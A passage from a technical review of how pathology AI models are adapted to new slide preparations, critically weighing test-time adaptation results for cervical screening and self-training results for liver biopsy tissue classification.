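| RC10 | 0.830 | 0.911 | 0.953 |
| RC11 | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.962 |
| RC12 | 0.871 | 0.916 | 0.941 |
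| RC13 | 0.635 | 0.815 | 0.880 |

With RC13 excluded, pretraining raised the average AUC by 0.052 and adaptation raised it by another 0.040. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so adaptation must have improved how the system ranked slides. But at RC11, sensitivity fell from 0.895 to 0.871 while specificity rose from 0.880 to 0.951, and RC12 had a similar trade-off. In screening, a small increase in missed lesions may matter more than a large drop in false alarms.

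The widths of the confidence intervals imply that the runs without adaptation used only about half as many test slides as the runs with it. The share of abnormal slides was nearly the same in both, so this probably didn't distort the comparison much. The RC13 results are less reliable. With pretraining alone, the reported accuracy (0.793) is below both the sensitivity (0.950) and the specificity (0.816), which is impossible because accuracy always lies between the two.

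The results also can't show whether adaptation closes a gap between preparations, because Jiang and colleagues report accuracy only by centre. The laboratories used three ways of depositing cells from liquid (natural settling, membranes and centrifuges) and four kinds of scanner. If Jiang and colleagues published which method each centre used, other researchers could at least regroup the existing scores by preparation.

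Prototypes could make diagnosis less accurate after a large change in preparation. In the earlier single cut-off example, if the new preparation adds one unit to every measurement, half the benign cells are closer to the malignant prototype. If it adds three units, 98% of them are, and adaptation would push them further towards the wrong diagnosis. Smart-CCS uses 1,024 features per cell, which may separate the diagnoses better than one measurement does, but it faces the same kind of risk.

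Adaptation methods often reduce accuracy. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) tested 20 of them on outlining structures in pathology images. Six improved the Dice score, the best by 8.6%, and 13 made it worse. A laboratory without labelled slides could not tell whether the method it had installed was helping or doing harm.

### Training on the model's own labels

In self-training, a teacher model labels new slides, and a student model learns from those labels and the experts' original ones. Li, Rajan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-training of Machine Learning Models for Liver Histopathology*, used this method to train models to sort tiles from biopsies of people with a fatty liver disease into 13 types of tissue feature.

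The teacher learned from 201 labelled patients. Students also used unlabelled slides from 202 more. For comparison, a fully supervised model had expert labels for all 403. The researchers tested the models on new patients from the same two clinical trials and on patients from three other trials, which differed in disease severity. The table gives F1 averaged across the 13 classes.

| Model | Same trials | Trial A | Trial B | Trial C |
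|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.492 | 0.481 | 0.328 | 0.431 |
| Student (meta pseudo labels) | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.365 | 0.474 |
| Expert labels for all 403 | 0.522 | 0.598 | 0.367 | 0.474 |

The student in the table was trained with a method in which the teacher keeps adjusting its labels according to how well the student does on the experts' labels. On three of the four tests, the student matched the model trained with twice as many expert labels. On trial A, its gain was little more than a third of the gain from the extra labels. Another approach to using the unlabelled slides did worse than the teacher on every test. The reported confidence intervals are so narrow, even for the 14 patients in trial B, that they were probably calculated as if tiles from the same patient were independent.

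This is good evidence that unlabelled slides can replace some labelling, but not that they help a model adapt to an unfamiliar source. The unlabelled slides seem to have come from the same trials as the labelled ones, and the gain was nearly as large on those trials (0.032) as on the others (0.037 to 0.044). All the slides had the same stain and make of scanner. On an unfamiliar preparation, many of the teacher model's labels could be wrong, and the student model would learn those mistakes.

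### What each method needs

| Method | New unlabelled slides | Computing | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stain normalisation | Only those it will recolour | Very little | Lost detail, cell size and cell arrangement |
| Image translation | Thousands of tiles of each preparation | Training two or more networks, then seconds to minutes per slide | Folds and tears, and doubt about whether redrawn detail is real |
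| Test-time adaptation | The current batch | A small update for every batch | Confident mistakes, which it may reinforce |
| Self-training | Slides from hundreds of patients, in the liver trial | Full retraining, sometimes more than once | Wrong labels from the first model |

None of these methods needs new diagnoses to run, but a laboratory needs some to check whether the method worked. It could also use them to try a simpler fix, resetting the original model's cut-off. If a pathologist diagnoses 100 frozen slides, for example, the laboratory could use half to reset the cut-off and the other half to compare the reset model with the adapted or translated version. If the two do equally well, the laboratory can keep its original model and images.
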